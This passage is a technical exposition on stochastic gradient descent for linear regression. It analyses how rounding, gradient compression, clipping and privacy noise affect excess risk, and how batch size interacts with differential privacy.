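An error δ_w in the weights changes a prediction by xᵀδ_w. Fixed-step rounding gives each weight an independent error, which affects the prediction in proportion to the size of the corresponding feature. The variance of the total change is therefore q_w‖x‖², and its average over x is q_w Tr(H), which is where the trace in the bound comes from.

For Gaussian features and batch size 1, the covariance of the resulting gradient noise works out exactly as

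q_w (Tr(H) H + 2H²)

The first part is structured, and the second is even weaker in directions where the data vary little. The general law then gives an excess risk of q_w(d + 2)Tr(H)/(2K), nearly the same as from label noise with variance q_w Tr(H). Relative rounding of the weights has no trace term. In that model the error is a random multiple of w, so each prediction changes by the same proportion, and the excess risk is about the same as from rounding the predictions.

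The table shows the approximate effect of each rounding near the best weights at batch size 1.

| Rounded quantity | Fixed-step rounding | Relative rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | adds q to σ² | adds q × mean squared label to σ² |
| Predictions | adds q to σ² | adds q × mean squared prediction to σ² |
| Residuals | adds q to σ² | adds qσ² to σ² |
| Weights, with master copy | adds q Tr(H) to σ² | adds q × mean squared prediction to σ² |
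| Features | adds q to every eigenvalue of H | multiplies every eigenvalue of H by 1 + q |

### Features

Write the rounded features as x̃ = x + δ. Since δ has mean zero for any given x, the cross terms vanish and

E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = H + E[δδᵀ]

This is H + qI for fixed-step rounding and (1 + q)H for relative rounding. The correlation between features and labels stays the same, because the rounding errors are independent of the labels. SGD therefore sees features that vary more than the real ones but predict the label no better, and the best response is to shrink the weights. Along direction i, the best weight becomes

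- λ_i/(λ_i + q) times its original value, with fixed-step rounding
- 1/(1 + q) times its original value, with relative rounding

In the two-direction example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, both true weights are 1, and q = 0.01. Fixed-step rounding shrinks the first weight by 1% and the second by half, which gives an excess risk of 0.0013, almost all of it from the second direction. Relative rounding shrinks both weights by 1%, which gives an excess risk of 0.00005. More data does not reduce the excess risk in either case, because SGD converges to the shrunken weights.

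The published bound on the approximation error is much looser. For fixed-step rounding in this example, it is about 0.6, because it applies the shrinkage of the weakest direction to the whole signal. It also includes an interaction between the shrinkage and the starting error. In the exact formula, this interaction fades as 1/K in every direction learned during training, but the bound omits the 1/K factor.

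Feature rounding also changes the variance. With fixed-step rounding, every eigenvalue of H̃ is at least q, so once ηK exceeds 1/q, all d directions lie above the threshold and contribute to the bound. The actual variance is lower if the test data are not rounded. In a long run, the recursion then gives about σ²λ_i/(2K(λ_i + q)) for direction i, compared with σ²/(2K) without rounding, because the added eigenvalue shrinks the weights more strongly, much as ridge regression does. If the deployed model also receives rounded features, each direction again contributes the full σ²/(2K).

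The problem arises because step 4 reuses the rounded features from step 2, so each rounding error is multiplied by itself. *The ZipML Framework for Training Models with End-to-End Low Precision* (2016) avoids this with "double sampling", which rounds each feature vector twice, independently, and uses one copy for the prediction and the other for the multiplication. The product of two independent errors has mean zero, so the gradient is unbiased. This does not double the data sent, because both copies round each value to one of the same two neighbouring levels, and the sender only needs to transmit how many times the lower one came up.

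Double sampling adds noise. For fixed-step rounding, the gradient noise at w⋆ has covariance (σ² + q‖w⋆‖²)(H + qI), which includes an isotropic part. In the two-direction example with σ² = 1, this noise adds about 0.000015 to the error after 100,000 steps, and its contribution keeps falling as 1/K. That is roughly 1% of the permanent error of 0.0013 that double sampling removes.

Relative rounding preserves the pattern of eigenvalues only because the model makes the whole error vector a multiple of x. If hardware instead makes an independent relative error in each coordinate, the rounded covariance is H + q Diag(H), where Diag(H) is the diagonal part of H. The two error models give the same covariance when the features are uncorrelated. But if the features are correlated and each has variance 1, Diag(H) is the identity, and floating-point rounding raises every eigenvalue by q, just as fixed-step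 rounding does. For example, the covariance matrix of two such features with a correlation of 0.99 has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, and independent relative errors with q = 0.01 double the smaller one.

### Simulations of quantised SGD

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on Gaussian data with d = 200, eigenvalues 1/i², all true weights equal to 1, σ² = 1 and batch size 1. They ran averaged SGD at error levels of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With relative rounding, the test error stayed close to that of full-precision SGD at every level. With fixed-step rounding, it increased with the error level. They saw the same pattern at batch size 10 and with eigenvalues that fall exponentially.

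The formula for the shrunken weights accounts for much of this. It gives the following permanent excess risk from rounding the features alone:

| Error level q | Fixed-step rounding | Relative rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.00008 |

By comparison, fixed-step rounding of the labels, predictions, residuals and weights at q = 0.01 would together raise the effective label noise by only about 5%.

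However, the two kinds of rounding add different amounts of noise at the same q. At q = 0.01, fixed-step rounding adds a total variance of 200 × 0.01 = 2 to the features, which is more than the 1.64 in the data themselves, while relative rounding adds 0.016. The simulations therefore exaggerate the advantage of relative rounding, because they compare noise levels that differ by a factor of about 120. Relative rounding would still do better at equal noise. If both added 0.016, the permanent increase in error from fixed-step rounding would be about 0.0015, or 18 times that from relative rounding.

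Fixed-step rounding also lowers the limit on the step size. The theory requires η to be below 1/(α Tr(H̃)), and here rounding raises the trace from 1.64 to 3.64, which cuts the limit by more than half.

Zhang and colleagues also used the Communities and Crime dataset, where the task is to predict the violent crime rate in about 2,000 US communities from 122 features. At q = 0.01, relative rounding again matched full precision and fixed-step rounding did not. As the theory predicted, fixed-step rounding severely distorted the measured eigenvalues, while relative rounding left their pattern largely intact. This test covers one real dataset at one error level, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any general ranking of number formats.

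### Rounding the gradient vector

When machines round the gradient before sending it, the rounding error enters after the residual is multiplied by x, as privacy noise does. Fixed-step rounding of each gradient coordinate adds qI to the noise covariance and q Tr(H⁻¹)/(2K) to the excess risk of the averaged iterate. Rounding the residual at the same q adds only qd/(2K). If H has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, rounding the gradient adds about 50 times as much excess risk as rounding the residual.

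Philippenko and Dieuleveut compare several ways of compressing a gradient that standard theory treats as equivalent. The usual measure is the largest possible ratio ω between the variance of the compression error and the squared length of the gradient. They hold ω fixed and ask what else matters. Three of their methods are

- **Quantisation**, in the simplest version of QSGD, which the previous section described.
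- **Sparsification**, which keeps each coordinate with probability p, divides it by p, and sets the others to zero.
- **Partial participation**, which sends the whole gradient, divided by p, with probability p, and otherwise sends nothing.

At the best weights, sparsification multiplies the mean square of each coordinate by 1/p but does not change the average product of two different coordinates, so only the diagonal of the noise covariance grows. Partial participation keeps or drops all coordinates together, so it multiplies the whole covariance by 1/p.

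| Method | Noise covariance C |
|---|---|
| Partial participation | σ²H/p |
| Sparsification | σ²[H + (1/p − 1) Diag(H)] |
| Quantisation | at most σ²[H − Diag(H) + √Tr(H) · √Diag(H)] |

The bound for quantisation is exact if every feature vector has the same length. All three methods have ω = √d when p = 1/(√d + 1), which is 1/11 for d = 100.

If the features are standardised to variance 1 and d = 100, sparsification adds 10σ²I to the covariance and quantisation adds at most 9σ²I, so quantisation is at least slightly better. If instead the features are independent with unequal variances, and every feature vector has been scaled to the same length, sparsification is better. It then gives 11σ²H, which is fully structured, while quantisation gives a multiple of √H, which decays much more slowly than H. With variances of 1/i⁴, Tr(CH⁻¹) is 1,100σ² for sparsification and about 352,000σ² for quantisation.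 This form of quantisation can only round a small coordinate to zero or to the full length of the vector, so it adds a lot of noise relative to that coordinate's size. Standardisation reduces this problem by removing the persistently small coordinates.

Partial participation is the safest of the three, since its noise is always structured. But on a single machine it amounts to taking fewer and larger steps. Philippenko and Dieuleveut point out that it greatly increases the higher moments of the noise, which they ignore in their analysis.

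The ranking was checked by computing Tr(CH⁻¹) on two real datasets: quantum, from physics, and CIFAR-10, whose small images were shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. After standardisation, partial participation did best on both datasets, followed by quantisation and then sparsification. Quantisation nearly matched partial participation when compression was light, but came closer to sparsification as compression grew stronger. After the data were rotated to make the features uncorrelated, sparsification tied with partial participation. On the raw data, quantisation was much worse than sparsification for quantum and much better for CIFAR-10, so no ranking holds for all datasets.

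They then trained on the standardised data for 5 million steps at batch size 16, using finer quantisation with 16 levels for CIFAR-10 and 8 for quantum. This quantisation performed about as well as partial participation and better than every other compression method. These runs passed over the data many times, so the one-pass theory does not cover them.

Quantisation and sparsification also need different numbers of bits at equal variance. At ω = √d and d = 100, the estimates are about 130 bits per gradient for quantisation and 320 for sparsification, so a comparison at equal bits would favour quantisation more than one at equal variance.

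### Storing only the rounded weights

The master copy uses memory that low precision is meant to save. Without it, each update starts from the rounded weights:

wₜ₊₁ = Q_w(wₜ) + (η/B) Σ …

The rounding error now moves the weights themselves. With a master copy, an error δ_w affects them only through the gradient, which multiplies it by ηxxᵀ. Without one, it enters at full size. In the recursion from the previous section, noise enters as ηζ, so a weight error with variance q_w is equivalent to isotropic gradient noise with

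s² = q_w/η²

Rounding the weights adds q_w Tr(H⁻¹)/(2η²K) to the excess risk of the averaged iterate and q_w d/(4η) to that of the last iterate. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for this case with an extra term that depends on η, K and the eigenvalues above the threshold in the same way as the averaged-iterate expression.

In the two-direction example with η = 0.1, K = 100,000 and q_w = 0.0001, rounding is equivalent to gradient noise with s² = 0.01. This noise adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the excess risk of the averaged iterate, half as much as the label noise does. With a master copy, the same rounding would add about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

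A smaller step size η normally reduces the effect of gradient noise. If rounding the weights adds an error of the same variance at every step, however, a smaller η increases the effect of that error, because each gradient step corrects less of it. Assuming a constant variance overstates this increase. Stored weights already lie on the grid, so when an update u is much smaller than the grid spacing Δ, stochastic rounding moves the weight to the next grid point with probability |u|/Δ. The variance of the rounding error is then about Δ|u|, which shrinks with η. With this variance, the last iterate's excess risk no longer depends on η, and the averaged iterate's excess risk grows as 1/η instead of 1/η².

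Relative rounding of the only copy of the weights can also make training unstable. Each step adds a random error proportional to the weights, and the gradient has to correct it even in the direction of H̃'s smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires q_w to be below about ηλ_min/8. With 200 eigenvalues of 1/i² and η = 0.1, this means a typical relative error below about 0.06%. Bfloat16 has a typical error of 0.2–0.3%, so the theorem would not cover it. Training might still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

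### Biased rounding and inexact sums

If rounding is biased, its errors no longer average out over time. Zhang and colleagues note that biased rounding of the weights, predictions or residuals would add to the bias term, but they do not calculate how much. A constant error b in the finished gradient, along a direction with eigenvalue λ, moves the final weight by b/λ and adds b²/(2λ) to the excess risk. An error of 0.001 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01 permanently adds 0.00005, which is five times the excess risk from label noise after 100,000 steps.

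Rounding residuals to the nearest grid point is much safer than this suggests, because label noise randomises where the residuals fall between grid points. If the label noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at least half the grid spacing, the average rounding error for any given x is less than 1% of the spacing. But weight updates are often much smaller than the spacing, so rounding them to the nearest grid point leads to the stagnation described earlier.

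Evidence from neural networks fits this distinction. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) found that 16-bit training needs stochastic rounding only for weight updates, and that rounding to nearest suffices for the other operations. Kahan summation can replace stochastic rounding in the weight updates. It stores each rounding error in an extra 16-bit variable and adds it back later. Either method allows training without 32-bit master weights.

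Zhang and colleagues also assume that the hardware computes every matrix product exactly and rounds only the result. A prediction is a sum of d products, so if a chip rounds the running total to a fixed grid after each addition, the error variance is about d times as large. This error is still structured, because it enters before the multiplication by x. In the product that forms the gradient, however, rounding the running total adds error after that multiplication. The noise then has an isotropic part, whose effect depends on Tr(H⁻¹), as it does when a machine rounds the gradient before sending it.

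## What do clipping and Gaussian noise do during training?

Clipping makes the gradient nonlinear in the weights, so the one-direction recursion used so far doesn't directly apply to private training. With many features, however, the effects of individual examples average out, so the excess risk follows a smooth, predictable curve. An equation for that curve separates the effect of clipping from that of the noise.

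### An equation for the excess risk

Bombari and colleagues study one-pass training at batch size 1 with Gaussian features and Gaussian label noise. Let t be the fraction of the data used so far, r(t) the excess risk at that point, and a = nη the step size multiplied by the number of examples. They write the clipping threshold as R = c√d, because the norm of one example's gradient grows as √d. (From here on, c is this threshold and not a noise variance.) If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then

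r′ = −2aD r + a²V (d/n)(r + σ²/2) + (2c²/ρ²)(d/n)² · [−(a²)′]

where a prime means the rate of change with t. D and V are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the effect of clipping, and both equal 1 if no clipping happens. The three terms are

- **Descent**, which lowers the excess risk in proportion to its current size.
- **Sampling noise**, which raises it because each step follows the gradient of a single example. It is proportional to the whole test error, r + σ²/2.
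- **Privacy noise**, which raises it in proportion to the square of the threshold and to 1/ρ².

With a constant step size and no clipping, the first two terms balance at r = (ηdσ²/4)/(1 − ηd/2), the level that the earlier recursion gave for the last iterate.

The factor −(a²)′ in the third term comes from the algorithm's privacy accounting. Replacing one record moves the weights by at most 2ηR in the step that uses it. Later steps cannot widen this gap as long as η‖x‖² ≤ 2, and the noise they add helps hide it. So the noise from that step onwards needs a combined standard deviation of only 2ηR/ρ. If the step size shrinks during training, later records need less noise than earlier ones, and each step only has to add the difference in variance.

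With a constant step size, the algorithm adds all its noise after the last step, which raises the excess risk by 2c²a²(d/n)²/ρ². If η² instead falls linearly to zero, every step adds the same amount. Its variance is then 1/n of what the first step would need if it had to protect its own record alone. (The choice between such schedules affects the achievable accuracy, which a later section covers.)

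Bombari and colleagues prove that the gap between the equation and an actual run shrinks roughly as 1/√n when d grows in proportion to n. In their simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 features and ten examples per feature, the two already agreed clearly at moderate sizes.

If the eigenvalues λ_i of H differ, each direction has its own equation, and the equations are coupled through r. The sampling term is proportional to λ_i but the privacy term is not, so clipping does not remove the contrast between structured and isotropic noise.

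### What clipping does to the gradient

The gradient from one example is u·x, where u = ⟨w, x⟩ − y is the prediction error. With 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1, the length of x is 31.6, give or take about 0.7. Clipping the gradient at c√d therefore has nearly the same effect as limiting u to the range from −c to c. Write clip(u) for the limited value. The two factors, which Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, introduced for SGD without privacy noise, are

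- descent factor: D = ‖E[clip(u) x]‖ / ‖E[u x]‖
- variance factor: V = E[clip(u)²] / E[u²]

For Gaussian features, D is the probability that an example is not clipped. This follows from Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, which gives E[clip(u) x] = E[clip′(u)] · E[u x]. The slope clip′(u) is 1 inside the threshold and 0 outside it, so its average is the share of unclipped examples. The average clipped gradient is therefore D times the average unclipped gradient, which means clipping shortens it without changing its direction.

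If the label noise is Gaussian too, then u is Gaussian with standard deviation τ = √(2r + σ²). Writing k = c/τ for the threshold in standard deviations, the factors become

D = erf(k/√2)

V = D − √(2/π) k e^(−k²/2) + k²(1 − D)

where erf is the error function, so that erf(k/√2) is the probability of falling within k standard deviations. Clipping at one standard deviation keeps 68% of the descent and 52% of the sampling variance. The privacy noise falls in direct proportion to the threshold, so moving from three standard deviations to one cuts its variance to a ninth.

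Dividing the step size η by D restores the average step to its length without clipping, but it also multiplies both noise variances by 1/D², which is 2.15 when the clipping threshold is one standard deviation. At that threshold, the sampling variance ends up about 11% higher than without clipping, but the privacy variance is still less than a quarter of what it would be with a threshold of three standard deviations.

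### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that d = 100, n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, and that the starting weights have an excess risk of 0.5. The step size is constant, so the privacy noise arrives at the end. For each threshold in the table, the step size satisfies aD = 5 late in training, so almost none of the starting error remains.

| Threshold c | D | V | Scaled step size a | Excess risk from sampling | Excess risk from privacy noise | Total |
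|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.009 | 64 | 0.0194 | 0.0082 | 0.0276 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 7.4 | 0.0143 | 0.0109 | 0.0252 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.0128 | 0.0453 | 0.0581 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.0128 | 0.5000 | 0.5128 |

When the clipping threshold c is 10, clipping almost never happens, and the noise undoes everything the model learned. Lowering c to 1 reduces the total by a factor of 20, but lowering it further to 0.1 makes little difference.

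This region is flat because, when c is well below τ, D is about 0.8c/τ and V is about c²/τ². Substituting these into the equation leaves c and a only as the product ca, so halving the threshold and doubling the step size changes nothing. Above τ, the two changes no longer cancel because D cannot exceed 1. A higher threshold then adds privacy noise, which grows as c², without speeding up the descent.

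Bombari and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for the constant step size and for the schedule with equal noise at every step. Up to logarithmic factors, and under a condition that keeps the privacy cost small, the excess risk is at least of order

d/n + max(1, c²)(d/n)²/ρ²

The 1 in max(1, c²) is the typical residual size, which is treated as a constant in this setting. In other units, c would be compared with the typical gradient norm instead of 1. The best step size for these two schedules has ca of order ln(n/d).

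Very low thresholds need step sizes larger than the privacy argument allows. The argument requires η‖x‖² ≤ 2, so a can be at most about 2n/d, or 200 in the example. A threshold of 0.01 would need a step size of about 640. The algorithm would then shorten its steps to stay within the limit, but still add noise for the step size the user requested.

Bombari and colleagues recount that earlier proofs for private linear regression set the clipping threshold so high that clipping almost never happened. This kept the problem quadratic but required extra noise. Brown and colleagues (2024) used this approach in their proof, but their experiments had the lowest error under heavy clipping.

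A fixed threshold can also become too high during training. If the labels contain almost no noise, the residuals shrink along with the excess risk, so a threshold that suited the start of training is far above them by the end. Bombari and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time in such cases, but leave the analysis to future work.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

They tested the advice by training over a grid of thresholds and step sizes at ρ = 0.1, with both schedules. Each grid used one of three datasets:

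- synthetic Gaussian data with 100 features and 100 or 1,000 examples per feature
- images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with 784 pixels as features and about 780 or 7,800 examples
- California housing prices, with 8 features and about 800 or 8,000 examples

On all three, the error rose when c went above 1 or a went above 2n/d. The best combinations lay roughly along the curve ca = ln(n/d), which is what interchangeable thresholds and step sizes should produce. (The curve gives no guidance for the smaller MNIST runs, where n = d and the logarithm is zero.)

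The MNIST result is more informative than the housing result because pixel values are far from Gaussian. The housing data have only 8 features, so they are a poor match for a high-dimensional theory. Some housing runs at larger n were also numerically unstable, and Bombari and colleagues left the few random seeds with very large final errors out of the plots. For both real datasets, they standardised the features using a separate part of the data without privacy protection, so making the whole pipeline private would add further error or privacy loss.

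### Noisy SGD without clipping

Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, leave clipping out. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate of the raw gradient, and include a ridge penalty, (β/2)‖w‖², which pulls the weights towards zero. They then replace the separate steps with a diffusion, a continuous random path that drifts along the average gradient while Gaussian noise shakes it. In the notation used here, the gradient noise at weights w has covariance

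C = 2L(w) H + s²I

where L(w) is the full test error, including σ²/2.

The expected test error L_k after k steps then follows from its own earlier values. With sums in place of their integrals, and a constant step size,

L_k = F_k + η² Σ Tr(H² M_{k−j}) L_j + ½η²s² Σ Tr(H M_{k−j})

where the sums run over all earlier steps j. F_k is the test error that noiseless training would reach by the same time, and M_m = e^(−2ηm(H + βI)) gives the share of a disturbance's variance that survives m steps in each direction. An equation in which an unknown curve depends on an integral over its own past is called a Volterra equation.

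The privacy sum does not depend on the past test errors L_j, so the direct contribution of the injected noise can be computed before training starts. The injected noise also contributes indirectly, because it affects the L_j that appear in the sampling sum. Without a ridge penalty, the privacy sum tends to ηs²d/4 in a long run, which agrees with the recursion for the last iterate.

Lin and colleagues prove that the test error of a single run stays within about 1/√d of this curve for up to roughly d ln d steps. They simulated runs with d = 1,000, n = 1,500, η = 0.05, β = 0.1 and s = 1, 1.25 or 1.5. Single runs followed the predicted curves closely, and more noise led to a higher final error. According to the equation, the injected noise contributes about 0.019 to the final error at s = 1 and about 0.043 at s = 1.5 for these settings.

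The simulated data have an effective dimension of only about 1.3, measured as the trace of E[xxᵀ] divided by its largest eigenvalue. The simulation draws each feature uniformly between 0 and 1/√d, so all features are positive and one direction accounts for three-quarters of the average squared length of x.

### Does clipping help or hurt?

Lin and colleagues also ran noisy SGD with clipping thresholds of 3, 5 and 7, and the unclipped version had the lowest test error. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to clip hard, because they kept the noise at s = 1.5 for every threshold. Lowering the threshold gave stronger privacy but didn't reduce the noise. Bombari and colleagues instead hold ρ fixed, so the noise falls with the threshold. At equal privacy, lowering the threshold from 7 to 3 would have cut the noise variance by a factor of 5.4.

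With the Gaussian noise fixed, clipping can only help by reducing the sampling noise, and for residuals that are close to Gaussian it doesn't reduce it enough to make up for the lost descent. The unclipped run should therefore do better, as it did. The thresholds were also high for this problem. The starting weights have a length of about 32, so the ridge penalty alone gives a gradient of length about 3.2, which falls to about 2.4 during training. The data's part of the gradient is much shorter. Thresholds of 5 and 7 would hardly ever have clipped anything, which fits Lin and colleagues' remark that large thresholds have little effect on the error.

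Their privacy figures are less well supported than their error curves. Without clipping, there is no limit on how far one record can move the weights, so they calculate the privacy loss of the diffusion to approximate that of noisy SGD. This approximation relies on a conjecture that the two processes have the same distribution in high dimensions. Their simulations support the conjecture, but their theorem covers only the test error and similar quadratic quantities. Even if the distributions converge, the privacy estimate might be wrong, because the Rényi divergence used to measure privacy is sensitive to rare outcomes.

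Two further choices make the figures estimates rather than guarantees. Lin and colleagues computed the privacy loss for the most revealing pairs of records in their own dataset, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible record. The diffusion also counts sampling noise from the other records as helping to hide the one that changed, even though differential privacy allows for an adversary who knows all the others. The injected noise is much larger than the sampling noise in these runs, so the second choice probably has little effect on the figures.

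The unclipped version appeared to offer better privacy than the clipped one at similar test error. Part of that advantage may come from comparing an approximation of the unclipped version's privacy loss with a worst-case bound, proven in earlier work, for the clipped runs.

### When clipping helps without privacy

Marshall and colleagues ask whether clipping is worth it when there is no privacy noise to reduce. Dividing the step size by D restores the descent and multiplies the sampling variance by V/D². Clipping therefore helps exactly when

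D²/V > 1

They prove that this never happens when the features and the label noise are both Gaussian. With the threshold at one standard deviation, the ratio is 0.90, and it falls towards 2/π, or about 0.64, as the threshold goes to zero. Clipping can therefore raise the sampling variance at equal descent by at most 57%. In private training, a lower threshold also reduces the privacy noise, which can easily outweigh this increase.

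Clipping helps when a few labels are badly wrong. Suppose 90% of labels are exact, 5% are too high by 3 and 5% are too low by 3. Late in training, when prediction errors on the exact labels have a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 clips almost none of those examples and shrinks the gradients of the bad ones by a factor of about ten. Then D is 0.90 and V is 0.02, so clipping reduces the sampling variance at equal descent by a factor of about 40. A large gradient is a reliable sign of a bad label in this example, but a much weaker one with Gaussian noise, because large residuals also carry a lot of the information about the weights.

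In simulations with 20% of labels wrong, clipped SGD learned faster and reached a lower error than unclipped SGD. With Gaussian label noise of the same variance, clipping brought no improvement. A simple rule that keeps the clipping threshold proportional to √(2r + σ²) performed almost as well as the best possible schedule. The equations also predicted the error curves of linear models trained on CIFAR-10 images and on Wikitext2 text, even though D was computed with the Gaussian formula.

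Clipping can also permit larger steps. It changes the largest stable step size by a factor of D/V, which is 1.32 for Gaussian data with the threshold at one standard deviation. But the wrong threshold can reduce the largest stable step size. In the example with bad labels, a threshold of 3 clips about half of the bad examples and barely shortens their gradients. D drops to 0.95 and V is about 0.97, so the largest stable step size shrinks slightly.

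The case for clipping is strongest when the label noise has infinite variance, as with the Cauchy distribution, because clipped SGD can still converge when unclipped SGD fails to. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) describes a more general result: clipped SGD converges if the gradient noise has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2, while plain SGD can diverge under this condition. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) extends such guarantees to private training on smooth convex problems, with any fixed clipping threshold.

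### When clipping biases the answer

Clipping can move the point where training settles, as well as slow the descent towards w⋆. Suppose a model predicts a single constant, and 90% of labels lie 1 below the true mean while 10% lie 9 above it. The errors around the mean average to zero, so SGD without clipping settles there. With residuals clipped at 3, an error of 9 counts as 3, and training settles 0.67 below the mean. This adds 0.22 to the excess risk, however much data there is. With a threshold of 1, training settles 0.89 below the mean, which adds 0.40.

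A threshold of 9 removes the bias in this example, but at the same ρ it requires nine times the privacy noise variance of a threshold of 3. More data reduces the harm from the noise but not from the bias, so the best threshold rises with dataset size.

Skewed label noise causes this bias only when the features do not cancel it. If x and −x are equally likely and the noise is independent of x, their clipped gradients cancel at w⋆, whatever the shape of the noise. Gaussian features with mean zero have this symmetry, so the bias does not appear in the equation of Bombari and colleagues. Skewed features break the symmetry, and so does an intercept, which acts as a feature that always equals 1. Symmetric label noise also prevents the bias, even when its tails are heavy.

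More general theory gives similar results. Chen and colleagues (2020), cited by Bombari and colleagues, show that private SGD makes progress if the gradient distribution is close enough to symmetric. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) compares several estimates of the clipping bias. In the estimate by Koloskova and colleagues (2023), the bias is of the order of the gradient noise's standard deviation, or of the noise variance divided by the clipping threshold. The second quantity shrinks only slowly as the threshold rises.

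A high enough clipping threshold can remove the bias in the long run. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, under a condition on the gradients near the solution, private SGD with a large enough fixed threshold has the same limiting distribution as the unclipped version, and applies the result to linear regression. Removing the bias is useful for confidence intervals, which need an estimate centred on the right value, but a high threshold loses the noise reduction that a low one brings.

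Practitioners often set the clipping threshold at a quantile of the current gradient norms, such as the median, instead of choosing a number. For Gaussian data, the quantile determines the descent factor D. Clipping at the median leaves half of the examples unclipped, so D = 0.5. Using a quantile does not remove the bias in skewed problems. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) shows that a bias remains at any fixed quantile, and that changing the quantile and the step size together during training removes it, even when the gradient noise has heavy tails.

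## How does the effect of the noise depend on batch size?

The privacy analysis in the last section used one example per step, whereas practitioners use hundreds or thousands. Over one pass through the data, whether larger batches make injected noise less harmful depends on where the noise enters. If each example has its own noise, batch size makes no difference to the harm. If a mechanism adds noise once to the sum of each batch's gradients, as DP-SGD does, larger batches reduce the harm. If it adds noise once to the averaged gradient, larger batches increase the harm.

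### One pass over the data

Let V be the covariance of one independent draw of noise. The noise covariance C of a step depends on whether averaging over the batch shrinks the draw before it reaches the weights. One pass takes K = n/B steps, so the general law for the averaged iterate, Tr(CH⁻¹)/(2K), gives the following values for the excess risk due to the noise.

| Where the noise enters | Noise covariance per step | Excess risk after one pass |
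|---|---|---|
| On each example, before averaging | V/B | Tr(VH⁻¹)/(2n) |
| Once, on the batch sum | V/B² | Tr(VH⁻¹)/(2nB) |
| Once, on the averaged gradient | V | B · Tr(VH⁻¹)/(2n) |

Label noise belongs in the first row. A larger batch makes each step less noisy but leaves fewer steps to average over, and the two effects cancel. Label noise therefore adds σ²d/(2n) to the excess risk at every batch size. The effects also cancel under local privacy, where each person adds noise to their own gradient.

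DP-SGD belongs in the second row, with V = z²R²I. The noise needed to hide one record in a sum does not grow with the number of other records, so one draw protects a whole batch, and a pass with larger batches needs fewer draws. At B = 1 this advantage disappears, and DP-SGD adds as much noise as local privacy does.

Rounding the averaged gradient to a fixed grid belongs in the third row, because each rounding error has the same variance at any batch size and larger batches leave fewer errors to average over.

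The last iterate follows the same pattern if the step size grows in proportion to B. This keeps ηK constant, so the starting error shrinks by about the same amount over the pass for every B. The last iterate's excess risk, ηTr(C)/4, is then constant in the first row, falls as 1/B in the second and rises in proportion to B in the third.

### A worked private example

Suppose that H = I, d = 100, n = 100,000, σ² = 1 and ρ = 1. Near the best weights, a typical gradient has length σ√d = 10, so let R² = d = 100. Varshney, Thakurta and Jain (2022), in *(Nearly) Optimal Private Linear Regression via Adaptive Clipping*, use a threshold of the same order in their analysis of one-pass private SGD. Assume also that the privacy guarantee compares a dataset with one in which a record's gradient is set to zero, so that z = 1/ρ. The privacy cost is then

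R² Tr(H⁻¹) / (2nBρ²) = 0.05/B

and the sampling error is σ²d/(2n) = 0.0005.

| Batch size B | Steps K | Excess risk from privacy noise | Excess risk from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The two effects are equal at B = d/ρ² = 100. This batch size rises quickly as privacy gets stronger. At ρ = 0.1 it is 10,000, which allows only ten steps.

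These figures ignore clipping. With the clipping threshold at one standard deviation, the correction from the last section multiplies the error from privacy noise by 2.15 and the sampling error by 1.11, which moves the crossing point to about 190. The choice of privacy convention has a larger effect. If the guarantee has to cover replacing one record with another, z doubles, the error from privacy noise becomes 0.2/B, and the crossing point moves to 400, even without the clipping correction.

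### What limits the batch size

A larger batch leaves fewer steps to reduce the error from the starting weights. Larger steps can make up for this until B reaches about Tr(H)/λ_max, which is 100 in the example, because the largest stable step size grows roughly in proportion to B up to that point. Beyond it, the largest stable step size levels off near the limit for exact gradients, so each further doubling of B halves the number of steps without allowing much larger ones.

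Suppose the starting weights have an excess risk of 0.5, the step size is 0.5 and the output is the average over the whole run. The starting error then contributes about 2/K². This is 0.00005 at B = 500, 0.0002 at B = 1,000 and 0.02 at B = 10,000, where the run has only ten steps. The total error is lowest at around B = 500, where privacy noise adds 0.0001.

Batch size is harder to choose when the eigenvalues are uneven. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, removing 99% of the starting error takes about 920 steps at the same step size, so B can be at most about 110. But privacy noise adds 100 times as much error in that direction as in one with eigenvalue 1, so that direction would benefit most from a larger batch.

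### Can small batches avoid the penalty?

The 1/B law comes from privacy accounting that protects each record even from someone who sees the weights after every step. The algorithm of Bombari and colleagues protects only the final weights, and so avoids the penalty at B = 1. With a threshold of one standard deviation and a constant step size chosen as in the last section, their equation gives a privacy cost of about 0.0001 for the worked example. Under the same replacement convention, step-by-step accounting gives 0.2 at B = 1 and would need a batch of nearly 2,000 to reach 0.0001.

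Shuffling the data in secret is another way to protect small batches, because an observer then doesn't know which step used a given record. Varshney and colleagues analyse this for linear regression at batch size 1. Shuffling reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each step by a factor of about √n, which would remove the penalty. But their proof requires ε to be at most about 1/√n, or 0.003 for 100,000 examples, which is far stricter than most applications need. Combined with the noise level, this condition requires n to grow as d².

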